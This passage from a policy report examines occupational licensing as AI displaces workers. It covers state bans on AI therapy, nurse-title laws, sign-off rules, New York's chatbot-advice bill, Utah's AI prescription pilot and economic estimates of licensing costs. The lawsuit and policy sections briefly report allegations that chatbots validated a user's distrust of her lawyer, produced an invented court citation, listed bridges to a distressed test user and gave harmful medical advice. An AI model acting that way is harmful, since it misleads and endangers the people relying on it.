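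The accountants' licence probably does not explain why they fared better than bookkeepers, who have none, because it covers only a small part of accountants' work and anyone may build a spreadsheet. According to the OECD, cheaper calculation allowed accountants to offer more sophisticated analysis, and customers bought more of it. Accountants raised their education requirement in the 1990s, but there is no clear evidence that they did so because of spreadsheets.

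Accountants may react differently if software also does the analysis. In a 2021 European Commission survey summarised by the OECD, accountants and architects tended to see automated online services as direct competition, while lawyers and engineers were more likely to see them as an addition to their work. The survey predates ChatGPT, so lawyers in particular may have changed their minds.

### Trades gaining workers and professions losing work

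The evidence suggests that an occupation is most likely to win legal protection from an influx of workers if it is organised and can point to a plausible danger to the public. Electricians meet both conditions. Carpenters and painters have a weaker case, because poor carpentry or painting rarely endangers customers as much as faulty wiring does.

But many electricians already have a licence, so they would have to seek stricter rules, such as more training hours or fewer apprentices for each qualified worker. The immigration study measures when a state first regulates an occupation, so it doesn't show whether competition later leads to tighter requirements. Requirements can also fall. States once required up to three years of training for barbers, but most had cut this dramatically by the 1930s, according to a research summary by Carollo and his co-authors for the Cato Institute.

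Legislation may also be too slow to help incumbents. Since 1950, a new form of regulation has typically taken about 17 years to spread from the first state to the 25th. If office workers can train as electricians in four years, many could qualify before most states had acted. States that already have a licensing board could move faster, because a board can sometimes change its rules without a new law.

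The historical evidence applies less well to professions that lose work to AI. Immigrants increased the number of people competing for a given amount of work, as former office workers would in the trades. AI instead reduces the work available to people, and harder exams don't help a profession that few people still want to enter. Its members would need a law that stopped customers from using software for certain tasks or required a licensed person to approve the result.

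However, professions have some political advantages. The evidence that associations win new laws comes from professions, whose work is usually more complex than a trade's. Professions could also argue that customers can't tell when an AI has made a serious mistake. An occupation whose work is complex but not dangerous would have a weaker case for a licence. States have tended to offer such occupations voluntary certification, which wouldn't stop customers from using software instead.

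A licence also can't preserve an occupation that customers no longer need. Minnesota began regulating watchmakers in 1943 and later required them to serve an apprenticeship and pass an examination. By the time the state repealed the law in 1983, it had fewer than 100 watchmakers left.

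## What AI-exposed professions are asking for

Most of the recent laws and bills that would protect professions from AI restrict the software rather than the people who may do the work. A legislature has four kinds of barrier to choose from:

| Barrier | What the law does | Whom it mainly holds back |
|---|---|---|
| New licence for people | Makes it illegal to do the work for pay without a licence | People who want to enter the occupation |
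| Ban on AI | Reserves a task for licensed people even if software can do it | Companies that would sell the task as an AI service |
| Protected title | Lets AI do the task but not under a name such as "nurse" | Companies that would market AI as a professional |
| Required sign-off | Lets AI draft or recommend, but makes a licensed person approve the result | Companies that would use AI alone |

A new licence for translators, for example, would stop an unemployed teacher from translating contracts for pay, but a company could still give the same contracts to a chatbot.

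The three barriers against AI usually build on an existing licence. The new bans on AI therapy largely rely on states' authority to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). States have no such definition of copywriting, but a state that licenses therapists has already defined therapy and decided who may offer it, so it can treat AI as an unlicensed provider.

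An unlicensed occupation would therefore probably need states to license its workers before it could get much protection from AI. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) surveys the 109 AI laws that American states had enacted that year by 1 July, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* covers AI rules for the professions. Neither mentions a new licence for programmers, translators or marketers. But both are about rules for AI, so they might not include a bill to license workers, and a campaign for one may exist.

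### Illinois bans AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bans anyone in Illinois from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it counsel clients, detect emotions, make treatment decisions by itself or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

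The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers worked with legislators and the state's licensing department, IDFPR, on the Illinois law prohibiting AI therapy. The association represents some of the therapists the law protects. The Act's only stated purpose is the safety of clients and consumers, but IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) also lists protecting the jobs of the state's mental health providers among the benefits. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

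As evidence of harm, supporters mainly cited tests with invented patients. IDFPR pointed to a news report in which a therapy chatbot recommended a small dose of methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. The Daily Herald describes a Stanford study in which researchers told chatbots that they had just lost their job, then asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and several chatbots listed bridges.

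Those answers could have been deadly, so the concern for patients is real. But the tests don't show how often chatbots harm actual users, or whether someone who can't afford a therapist would be better off with no help. The tests also date from the first half of 2025, and newer systems may do better, but the ban would apply no matter how well they did.

The Act may also fail to cover much of the competition therapists face. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and it doesn't specify how this exemption applies to general chatbots. A man may still be able to talk to ChatGPT about his divorce as he did before, even though a company can't sell a carefully tested therapy product in Illinois unless a therapist conducts the sessions.

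### Therapy laws in other states

Nevada also restricted AI therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $15,000, according to Quartz (2026). School counsellors there may use AI to tidy their notes, but not to assess from a student's words whether the student is in crisis.

Becker's Behavioral Health lists five more states that passed restrictions in 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In addition to restricting practice, Colorado forbids insurers and public health programmes to pay for psychotherapy that an AI performs, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The payment ban may be easier to enforce than a ban on the therapy itself, because the state can check insurers' payments but can't listen to private conversations.

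Vermont lets companies offer AI therapy in studies that an ethics board has approved, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Such studies could show whether the restrictions protect patients. Without this exception, a ban makes it harder to collect the evidence that might justify repealing it.

### The title "nurse"

Oregon's House Bill 2748 is much narrower. It bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using nursing titles and their abbreviations (Oregon Legislature, 2025). The governor signed it on 24 June 2025 (BillSponsor, 2025).

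Its sponsor, Travis Nelson, is both a legislator and a nurse. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that nurses had become anxious when a technology company announced an AI program, priced at $9 an hour, for tasks that nurses usually do at about ten times that rate. *Proposed Oregon legislation blocks AI tools from using ‘nurse’ title* (Danford, 2025) noted that nursing organisations strongly supported the bill. The public reason Nelson gave in *Nurse Title Protections* was instead that patients could be confused about who was caring for them. This concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction rather than a record of harm.

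The law probably does little for nurses' pay, because a hospital can still buy the $9 program and call it a "care assistant". Patients might object if they knew, but the hospital chooses the staff and the software, and it knows what it is buying. A protected title is worth more when customers choose the provider themselves and care about the credential. Even then it may be worth little, since hardly any of the homeowners in Farronato and colleagues' survey chose a tradesperson because of the licence.

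Several states have applied the same idea to therapy. The Tennessee law on Becker's list bars companies from developing or deploying an AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Idaho, Georgia and Colorado have similar rules.

Pennsylvania is relying on an older law. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Manatt Health explains that the state accuses the company itself of practising medicine without a licence and is seeking a court order without first having to prove that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim by July. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could bring similar cases without passing new laws.

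### Approval by a licensed person

Sign-off rules have spread furthest in health insurance. In 2026, Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws that stop insurers from refusing to cover treatment based on AI alone and require a human reviewer. From 2028, Illinois will go further by forbidding insurers to use AI to downcode claims, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Downcoding will require a review led by a physician.

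The Illinois rule benefits doctors by creating reviewing work for some of them and making it harder for insurers to cut the bills of the rest. Its limits on refusals also benefit patients, since a wrong refusal can leave them without treatment. Because the two groups' interests align so closely, it is hard to say whose were decisive.

Texas requires behaviour analysts, who treat conditions such as autism, to personally check all treatment materials that AI has helped to produce and to record that they have done so.

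A sign-off rule keeps licence holders in the process but may not protect many of their jobs. Suppose 100 lawyers spend all their time writing contracts, at two hours each. If an AI writes the drafts and a lawyer can check one in 20 minutes, 17 lawyers can do the work of 100. Clients would have to buy six times as many contracts to keep all 100 busy. That could happen if contracts became much cheaper, but it seems unlikely.

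Sign-off can also become a formality, as supervision has for some California licence holders who each cover several building firms. A doctor who approves AI recommendations all day could check very little. The public would then be paying for a sign-off that protected the doctor's income without making anyone safer.

### New York's bill on professional advice

The broadest proposal is a New York bill, S7263, which would make companies liable for some of the professional advice their chatbots give. It covers 14 professions, including law, medicine and engineering. StateScoop reported in March 2026 that the bill would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would break licensing laws if it came from a person. A Senate committee had approved the bill 6–0.

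A New York bill would let chatbot users sue for their losses, and a company couldn't escape liability by warning them that they were talking to a machine, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The bill would apply to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not to a developer that only licensed its technology to another company.

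The bill's official title refers to chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals, which makes the bill sound like a protected-title law. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. A chatbot that explained how to contest a parking fine might break the law even if it never claimed to be a lawyer. A cautious company would probably make its chatbot refuse far more questions than a court would require.

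The bill has since stalled. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that it went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and was still pending there. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) lists four sponsors and shows that senators amended the text after the committee vote. Whether a professional body asked for the bill is less clear than in Illinois or Oregon.

### Suing AI companies for unlicensed practice

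A court could ban AI without new legislation by ruling that an AI company already breaks the licensing laws. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first cases to raise this question. The case was still pending in a federal court in Illinois in October 2026.

According to the insurer Nippon Life, a woman named Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her the settlement didn't allow this. She allegedly gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and, Nippon says, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation. Nippon is suing OpenAI for the trouble this caused, and one of its claims is that OpenAI practised law without a licence.

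Kalish thinks a friend who had given her the same help would clearly have broken the law. People may represent themselves in court, but that exemption doesn't cover an unlicensed person who advises them. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. The company also argues that ChatGPT improves access to justice. Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for the tool, and has quoted the company's description of other AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

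Nippon is relying on a nineteenth-century law written for unlicensed individuals, but Kalish considers a 1917 Illinois law the more obvious fit. That law forbids corporations to provide legal services to customers, so legislators have dealt with competitors other than unlicensed individuals before. If OpenAI wins under the older law, a later plaintiff might still be able to sue under the 1917 one.

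No bar association brought this case, and it alleges harm to an opposing party that had to answer the filings. In other cases, plaintiffs say they or their relatives were harmed. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce her anti-seizure drugs. She later died. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that bad advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

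No court has tested these allegations. If true, they are much stronger evidence of harm than chatbots' answers to fictional patients, and they come from people with no professional income to protect. But individual cases can't show whether medical advice from AI does more harm than good overall, because someone whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time has no reason to sue.

### Whether lawyers can protect themselves

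*Lawyers are uniquely well placed to resist AI job automation*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that lawyers may manage to protect their profession by law. They have a motive because much of their work could be automated, and unlike most exposed workers, they help draft legislation and know how to use it. The essay predicts that they will avoid obviously self-serving proposals and support a law that protects several professions at once.

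A note added to the essay in March 2026 discusses the New York bill, which covers lawyers and 13 other professions and is presented as a consumer protection measure. The bill resembles the law the essay predicted, but this is weak support for the essay's argument unless lawyers pushed for it, since a politician worried only about bad advice from chatbots might have written the same bill.

One reader objected in the comments that Americans have a right to represent themselves and draft their own contracts, and that the main threat to lawyers is clients who do this with an AI's help. Another reader answered that a law could hold the AI company responsible for the advice instead of punishing the client, and that the large companies might then voluntarily restrict their chatbots to avoid lawsuits. The Nippon case shows that this is a real possibility.

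But the threat of a lawsuit would work poorly against models that people download and run on their own computers. No company supervises those conversations, and one reader pointed out that developers don't know how to make a downloadable model reliably refuse legal questions. A ban would therefore deter ordinary clients more than determined ones.

Lawyers might also break a rule against using AI for legal research. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because each lawyer could save time by using AI secretly and checking the result. Lawyers' interests are also mixed. Thomson Reuters reports that they expect AI to save them five hours a week, but that 65 per cent of the people in its 2026 survey saw it as at least somewhat of a threat to jobs.

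The most serious weakness may be that a law could protect lawyers without protecting most people who work for them. Paralegals and legal secretaries spend much of their time searching and organising documents, and a lawyer can hand that work to an AI while remaining responsible for the result. Giving lawyers the exclusive right to sign court filings would not stop a firm from dismissing its paralegals, who might then look for work in the trades.

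"Uniquely" also looks doubtful so far. Therapists and nurses, not lawyers, obtained new state laws against AI in 2025. Lawyers may have felt less need for such laws because unlicensed practice of law was already illegal.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Some governments are instead relaxing their rules for AI. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules for companies that want to test AI under state supervision. In January 2026 it made an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. State and federal rules don't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

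The software can renew prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start or change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If that proves safe, the physician reviews each renewal soon after it goes to the pharmacy. In the last phase, physicians check only a random sample.

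Utah has in effect started with a sign-off rule and a plan to remove it. The first two phases require a review of every renewal. If the third phase sampled 5 per cent, physicians would review 500 of every 10,000 renewals, plus any cases that the software passed to them.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called overseeing refills a task "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". It said renewals require clinical judgement because a patient's dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use. Its letter gave no example of a patient whom the trial had harmed.

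The state refused the next day. It said that a physician was still approving every renewal and that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. It offered to share the results with the board, including how often the software and the physicians agreed. The board could do little more, because in Utah it only advises the department that issues licences.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also asked for a suspension, and its members don't earn refill fees, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the opposition. The board mainly feared that patients would go without a doctor's judgement, so its medical argument would be stronger in the third phase than in the first.

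The trial has since grown into a wider programme. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that Utah was also waiving licensing rules for some dental diagnoses and for a youth therapy programme. In October, Stevens' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reported that new trials would cover acne and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined. Utah is also using outside evaluators, which matters because the state would otherwise be judging its own policy.

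Legislators in Idaho and Iowa considered going further by licensing AI itself to practise medicine. Their bills would have created a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice to license AI systems in tiers, based on their tasks and how independently they performed them. A company could have started with a supervised two-year provisional licence, similar to an apprenticeship. Both legislatures ended their 2026 sessions without passing the bills.

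### Allensworth's criticism of licensing boards

The Utah dispute supports part of an argument that Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor and author of *The Licensing Racket*, made in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Licensing boards consist mostly of members of the profession. She said they know their own work very well but aren't experts in regulation and don't understand how it slows the adoption of new technology.

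Her example comes from Tennessee, which until recently licensed people who install alarm systems. A programmer there had built an AI that recognised faces, to help schools and hospitals keep out known sex offenders. The alarm board decided this was close enough to installing an alarm and told him he needed a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and he said competitors caught up with him in the meantime. The same board pursued someone who had put up a neighbour's doorbell camera.

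Allensworth accepts that a chatbot may give bad legal advice. But she thinks lawyers also dislike cheap contracts because they reduce lawyers' income, and that people who can't afford a lawyer could benefit a great deal. She expects the profession to resist and then give way, as medical boards did when the pandemic made them accept more remote consultations. She thinks much of what now counts as practising law will stop requiring a lawyer.

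Her criticism fits the alarm case better than the new laws. Illinois's elected legislature banned AI therapy unanimously, so changing who sits on licensing boards, as she suggests, would not have prevented the ban. A board also isn't wrong just because its members come from the profession. Doctors who object to automatic refills may be defending their income, but they are also the most likely to know what can go wrong.

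The pandemic example also shows how limited such a change can be. Medical boards accepted the new technology but kept the barrier to competition from other states. As Allensworth points out, a patient still generally needs a doctor licensed in the patient's state.

### Whether restriction or relaxation is winning

More states have restricted AI than have waived rules for it, at least in mental health. Seven states passed limits on AI therapy in 2025 and the first half of 2026, while only Utah has a substantial waiver programme. Texas has a similar scheme, but Manatt Health found no public sign that anyone had used it. Connecticut has only ordered a plan for one, due in 2028.

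Support for restrictions is also bipartisan. Babwah Brennen finds that Republican and Democratic states are increasingly passing similar laws on mental health and professional licensing. The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws, and a draft bill in Congress would block some of them for three years. But the bill applies only to laws on developing AI models and leaves states free to regulate how the models are used, so limits on AI therapy would probably stay in force.

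Outside mental health, the professions have gained much less. Legislators in 27 states introduced 46 bills on AI in health care in 2026, but only seven had become law by July, and some of those merely require providers to tell patients when they use AI. Oregon has protected the title "nurse", and a bill to protect New York's lawyers has stalled.

Payment rules may eventually matter more than these laws. A new Medicare programme for chronic conditions pays providers between $180 and $360 per patient per year, far less than comparable services now charge. Manatt Health expects providers to rely heavily on AI as a result. Even with no other costs, $360 would cover only four hours a year with a clinician who earned $90 an hour.

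People are already using AI for work reserved for licensed professionals. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 per cent of court filings by people who represented themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the true figure may be higher or lower. Some of these people would never have hired a lawyer, so their use of AI did not take work from one.

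Legal barriers to AI are therefore growing in a few professions, while its use is growing in nearly all of them. Where the barriers work, fewer licensed professionals will need other jobs, so slightly fewer might try to enter the trades. But most clerks and programmers, who are more likely than therapists to want an electrician's apprenticeship, are not covered by licensing laws that a legislature could extend to restrict AI.

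## What new licences would cost and who would pay

A ban on AI therapy deprives patients of a cheaper service. A new licence for human workers has wider costs, because everyone who wants to do the work must train, and it keeps some people out altogether. Kleiner and Soltas tried to weigh these costs against what customers gain from better-trained workers. They concluded that the costs are larger, at least in occupations that some American states license and others don't.

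### Comparing states that disagree

Kleiner and Soltas used data on 624,723 workers in 483 occupations from the federal household survey for 2015 to 2018. For each occupation in each state, they calculated the share of workers who reported a government licence and treated that share as a measure of the state's policy.

The method compares wages both between states and between occupations. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and Wisconsin doesn't. If dental assistants earn 10 per cent more in Minnesota, but people in other occupations also earn 4 per cent more there, the method attributes only the remaining 6 per cent to the licence.

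Licensing every worker in an occupation where none had been licensed raised hourly pay by 15 per cent and weekly hours by 3 per cent, and reduced employment by 29 per cent. Young people entered the occupation about 1.1 years later, and employment of people aged 25 or under fell by 48 per cent. A new licence would therefore most affect the young graduates who are now finding it hard to start an office career, although some would be delayed rather than kept out.

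Licensing mainly kept out people who tend to change occupation. Kleiner and Soltas divided workers into four groups by how often people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex, switch occupation. Employment fell by 51 per cent in the group that switches most and hardly changed in the two that switch least. Someone who wanted a trade only until office hiring recovered would have little time to earn back the cost of the training.

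The employment figure shrinks to about 8 per cent, and could be due to chance, when Kleiner and Soltas compare only similar occupations within a state. They also think errors in people's answers about licences make their estimates somewhat too large, and they admit they don't fully understand why states license different occupations.

### From employment to a loss of 12 per cent

Kleiner and Soltas infer gains and losses from people's choices. If the higher pay more than made up for the training, more people would enter the occupation, so a fall in employment means workers are worse off. If the training were worth more to customers than the rise in price, they would spend more in total on the occupation's services, so a fall in spending means customers are worse off.

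The losses are percentages of the occupation's surplus, which is everything that workers and customers gain because the occupation exists. To calculate them, Kleiner and Soltas had to assume how readily workers change occupations and how readily customers switch to other services. Their main estimate sets both elasticities at 3, which gives:

loss to workers = fall in employment / 3 = 24.3 / 3 = 8.1 per cent

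loss to customers = 0.6 × fall in spending = 0.6 × 5.8 = 3.5 per cent

Licensing reduces an occupation's surplus by about 12 per cent. Workers bear 70 per cent of that loss and customers 30 per cent. In an occupation with a surplus of $10 billion a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion, with $840 million falling on workers and $360 million on customers.

The published losses imply that employment falls by about 24 per cent. If it fell by the headline figure of 29 per cent, the total loss would be about 16 per cent. Other plausible elasticities give total losses of 8 to 22 per cent. The loss to customers is small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that licensing makes workers worse off is stronger.

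### Why workers lose when pay rises

A newcomer has to give up time to get a licence, and Kleiner and Soltas put the cost of that time at about 11 per cent of lifetime income. The licence also loses its value if she changes occupation or, often, if she moves to another state, and about 11 per cent of licensed workers do one or the other each year. With this risk included, the study's figures imply a total cost equal to about 26 per cent of pay. A licence that raises pay by 15 per cent covers a little under 60 per cent of that cost.

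Existing workers whom the law exempts from the training still gain. Workers who enter the trade later lose, as do those who would have entered it but now do work they like less or that pays less.

### Occupations that no state licenses

The method compares states that license an occupation with states that don't, so the estimate doesn't cover doctors, whom every state licenses, or cashiers, whom none does. It does cover electricians, because the share who report having a licence varies widely between states. But Kleiner and Soltas warned in the 2019 version of their paper that they couldn't reliably judge any single occupation.

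They did find that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern holds at the extremes, a licence adds about 50 per cent to what customers will pay in an occupation that every state licenses, and nothing in one that no state licenses. Licensing doctors, which every state does, is therefore probably worth its cost.

A new licence for translators or programmers would probably do worse than the average licence. If it required the same training and customers placed no value on it, the study's formula gives a loss of about 26 per cent of the surplus, or $2.6 billion out of $10 billion. This estimate is rough, because occupations with similar rates of licensing differ widely in how much customers value it.

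The estimate also leaves out harm to third parties, such as the neighbours of someone whose wiring catches fire. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that preventing such harm would have to be worth about 9 per cent of the price of the work for each year of required training to reverse their result. They think a benefit that large is implausible for most of the occupations they studied, though they acknowledge there is little evidence.

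It is easier to believe for electricians than for opticians. The estimate also assumes that customers know what training is worth to them, but hardly any homeowners in Farronato and colleagues' survey chose a tradesperson because of the licence. Kleiner and Soltas themselves suggest that licensing plumbers and electricians may stop misinformed customers from hiring a handyman for the wrong job. Their 12 per cent estimate is therefore a better guide to the cost of new licences for office occupations than to the cost of existing electrical licences.

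### Who pays during an influx

Kleiner and Soltas compare states whose laws have mostly been in force for years, so most of the workers they count had to train for their licence. During a sudden influx, the costs would fall on different people. Return to the region with 1,000 electricians, where 200 trained newcomers would lower the wage from $30 to $25. Suppose that a fixed limit keeps them out and that the most they can earn elsewhere is $20. If everyone works 2,000 hours a year, the limit has these effects:

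| Group | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 existing electricians | +$10.0 million |
| Customers | −$10.9 million |
| 200 people kept out | −$2.0 million |
| Total | −$2.9 million |

Customers pay $5 an hour more for the work they still buy, which costs them $10 million, all of which goes to the electricians. They lose another $0.9 million because they go without some work they would have bought at $25 an hour. Each person kept out of the trade loses $10,000 a year, as much as each incumbent gains, but there are five times as many incumbents.

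In the example, the newcomers are already trained. If each had to spend $60,000 on training, the loss to those kept out would fall to about $1.1 million. Some of the customers paying to protect electricians from this competition would themselves be office workers who had lost their jobs.

### Lower pay in other occupations

A licence can also lower the earnings of people who never wanted to enter the licensed occupation. Dodini (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Occupational Licensing*, compared similar workers in local labour markets on either side of state borders. Earnings across all occupations were 1.6 to 2.3 per cent lower where the licensed share of workers with similar skills was 10 percentage points higher. For someone earning $40,000, that is $640 to $920 a year. The losses were larger for women, black workers and Hispanic immigrants.

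Dodini found that employment fell in these other jobs, whereas it would have risen if people shut out of licensed work had been crowding into them. The fall fits his view that employers can pay less when their workers have fewer other jobs to move to.

A shop could pay a former clerk less for the same reason if she could not find an apprenticeship. Crowding might also lower her pay if AI displaced many more people than licences normally turn away.

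Dodini calculates that for every extra dollar workers earn from licences in their own occupation, they lose about $2.23 because of licences in others. A rough check gives a similar ratio. If a fifth of workers are licensed and earn 8 per cent more as a result, licensing adds 1.6 per cent to average pay. By Dodini's estimates, that much licensing in other occupations would lower a worker's pay by 3.2 to 4.6 per cent. But this extrapolates from differences between neighbouring places to all licensing, and neighbouring states may differ in other laws that affect pay, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

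Cato Institute (2026) reports that countries that license more workers tend to have lower output per person and more informal work. These countries also tend to be worse governed, which could explain both the lower output and the licensing.

### Robots and the children of the 1980s

The R Street Institute argues that licensing would hold back workers displaced by AI. Its most striking evidence is a study of industrial robots, which it summarises as showing that lighter licensing can offset more than 90 per cent of automation's harm to workers' ability to move up the income ladder.

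The study is a working paper by Pradyot Sharma, Alicia Plemmons and Vincent Geloso. Geloso explains in The Daily Economy's *Regulatory Burden Falls Hardest on the Poor* that they used data on about 600 American commuting zones, areas where people tend to both live and work. The data showed each zone's income mobility, or how far the incomes of children born in the 1980s depended on their parents' incomes, and how exposed local industry was to robots. They then compared states that license many low- and middle-income occupations with states that license fewer.

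Geloso gives a lower figure than R Street, writing that states with less stringent licensing avoided 49 to 85 per cent of the harm. If robots moved the average poor child in a strict state four places down a national income ranking of 100 places, they would move the average poor child in a lenient state down 0.6 to 2 places by Geloso's figures and less than 0.4 by R Street's. The two sources' figures may come from different versions of the paper or different measures of mobility.

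Neither figure shows that licensing caused the difference. States that license lightly may also have lower taxes, weaker unions or different industries, and any of these could help a region recover from factory closures. Geloso's example of a place that adapts badly has strict firing laws, high minimum wages and heavy taxes as well as licences. The study also measures how the children fared decades later, so it doesn't show whether laid-off machine operators were refused licences.

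Two other studies provide limited evidence. *The effects of growth in occupational licensing on intergenerational mobility* (Meehan, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) found that growth in the licensing of low-income occupations was associated with a fall of 1.6 to 6.2 per cent in upward mobility at county level. This is also a correlation, and Timmons has long criticised licensing. *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (Heyman and Olsson, 2022) studied automation rather than licensing, but its design was better suited to showing cause. It matched individual Swedish parents whose jobs were exposed to robots in the 1990s with similar parents, and looked at their children up to thirty years later.

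The robot result may not apply as well to AI. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, many of whom could easily have moved into a manual trade if the law had let them. A payroll clerk displaced by AI would have to learn the trade first, so abolishing the licence would help her less. R Street acknowledges that the study concerns robots but says the mechanism is the same. That is a reasonable guess, but the study gives no evidence for it.

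### The case for loosening licences

R Street wants governments to reform or, ideally, abolish licences, and prefers this to retraining schemes or redistribution. It argues that the damage from an economic shock depends partly on the rules already in force. Displaced workers who can move quickly into growing occupations spend less time unemployed and need less public support, so voters have less reason to demand a halt to AI.

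It also argues that AI makes it cheaper to start a firm, for example by doing the bookkeeping, but that a licence may stop the founder from selling anything. The argument applies more to contractor licences than to journeyman licences. Germany's deregulated crafts gained many firms but no extra jobs relative to other crafts.

But looser licensing wouldn't create training places. If Texas abolished its journeyman's licence, a former clerk who had found a training place could sell simple electrical work after one year instead of four. That would help her but expose her customers to the risks of her incomplete training.

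### The case for keeping them

Frank Pasquale and Sandeep Vaheesan defend licences in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*. Pasquale is a law professor at Cornell, and Vaheesan is legal director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. They argue that customers can't judge the quality of some services, and that in others a single mistake does so much damage that the state should prevent it, as when an untrained plumber floods a block of flats. They also see licences as a partial replacement for unions, which have lost members and bargaining power since the 1970s.

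They ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers earning $10,000 a year than with 50 earning $20,000. The hairdressers' total pay is the same either way. The answer depends largely on what the other 50 would do. If they could earn $15,000 in an office, the town might be better off with fewer hairdressers. If AI had taken the office jobs and they could earn only $5,000, the licence would double the pay of half the group by halving that of the rest. The argument is therefore weakest when AI has taken other jobs, which is when tradespeople would want to use it.

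In *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)*, Pasquale and Vaheesan answer the complaint that licences interfere with a free market. They argue that no market exists without law, because the state also creates property, contracts, patents and companies. They see a licence as another such rule, which a democratic government may use to raise wages or steady employment as well as to protect customers.

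This is a good answer to anyone who thinks licences are illegitimate in principle. But it doesn't show that a particular licence does more good than harm, and Pasquale and Vaheesan accept that some requirements hurt marginalised people. They want critics to examine licensed occupations one at a time, which is sensible given how much the effects seem to vary.

Pasquale and Vaheesan also raise a point about fairness that reformers tend to overlook. Governments tell workers to invest in skills, then propose to remove part of the reward. Trade agreements can entitle foreign investors to compensation when new regulations harm their investments, and Pasquale and Vaheesan ask why workers shouldn't have a similar right when deregulation harms theirs. An electrician who spent four years as an apprentice has a stronger claim of this kind than someone who was already in a trade when a new licensing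 law exempted them from training.

### Whether licences make work safer

Safety is the strongest argument for licensing electricians, but there is little evidence that licences improve it. The research on electricians' pay found that licensing had no systematic effect on their injuries or deaths. Their injury rate fell by almost two-thirds from 1992 to 2007, while more states began to license the trade. But from the mid-1990s, new federal rules also required electricians to do less work on live circuits.

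These figures cover electricians but not their customers. *Electrician Licensing In Missouri* (Stokes, 2014), an article for the free-market Show-Me Institute, cites a study in which the economists Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found more electrocutions in places with stricter licensing. According to Stokes, licences make electricians expensive, so more people do their own wiring and some of them die.

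The finding doesn't prove that licences cause deaths, because places with dangerous old wiring might have more electrocutions and adopt stricter rules for that reason. But the mechanism is plausible, and an influx of workers would make it more important. If a licence kept the wage at $30 when it would otherwise fall to $25, households with less money would have another reason to do their own electrical work.

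The evidence from other occupations is mixed. Law and Kim found that early medical licensing was associated with fewer deaths that competent doctors could prevent. Pasquale and Vaheesan cite 43 deaths over ten years in unlicensed day care in Virginia, but that figure means little without the death rate in licensed day care.

Studies often find only a weak link between licensing and quality. Jackson suggests one reason is that the fees and minimum levels of age and schooling that keep people out may have little to do with skill. An electrician's supervised hours are more closely related to skill. A state that wanted to reduce the burden without increasing the danger could start with the fees and minimum ages, though this would let in few additional electricians.

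### Certification instead of a licence

If certification replaced the licence, a former clerk could sell electrical work before she qualified. R Street favours replacing licences with certificates that private bodies would compete to issue.

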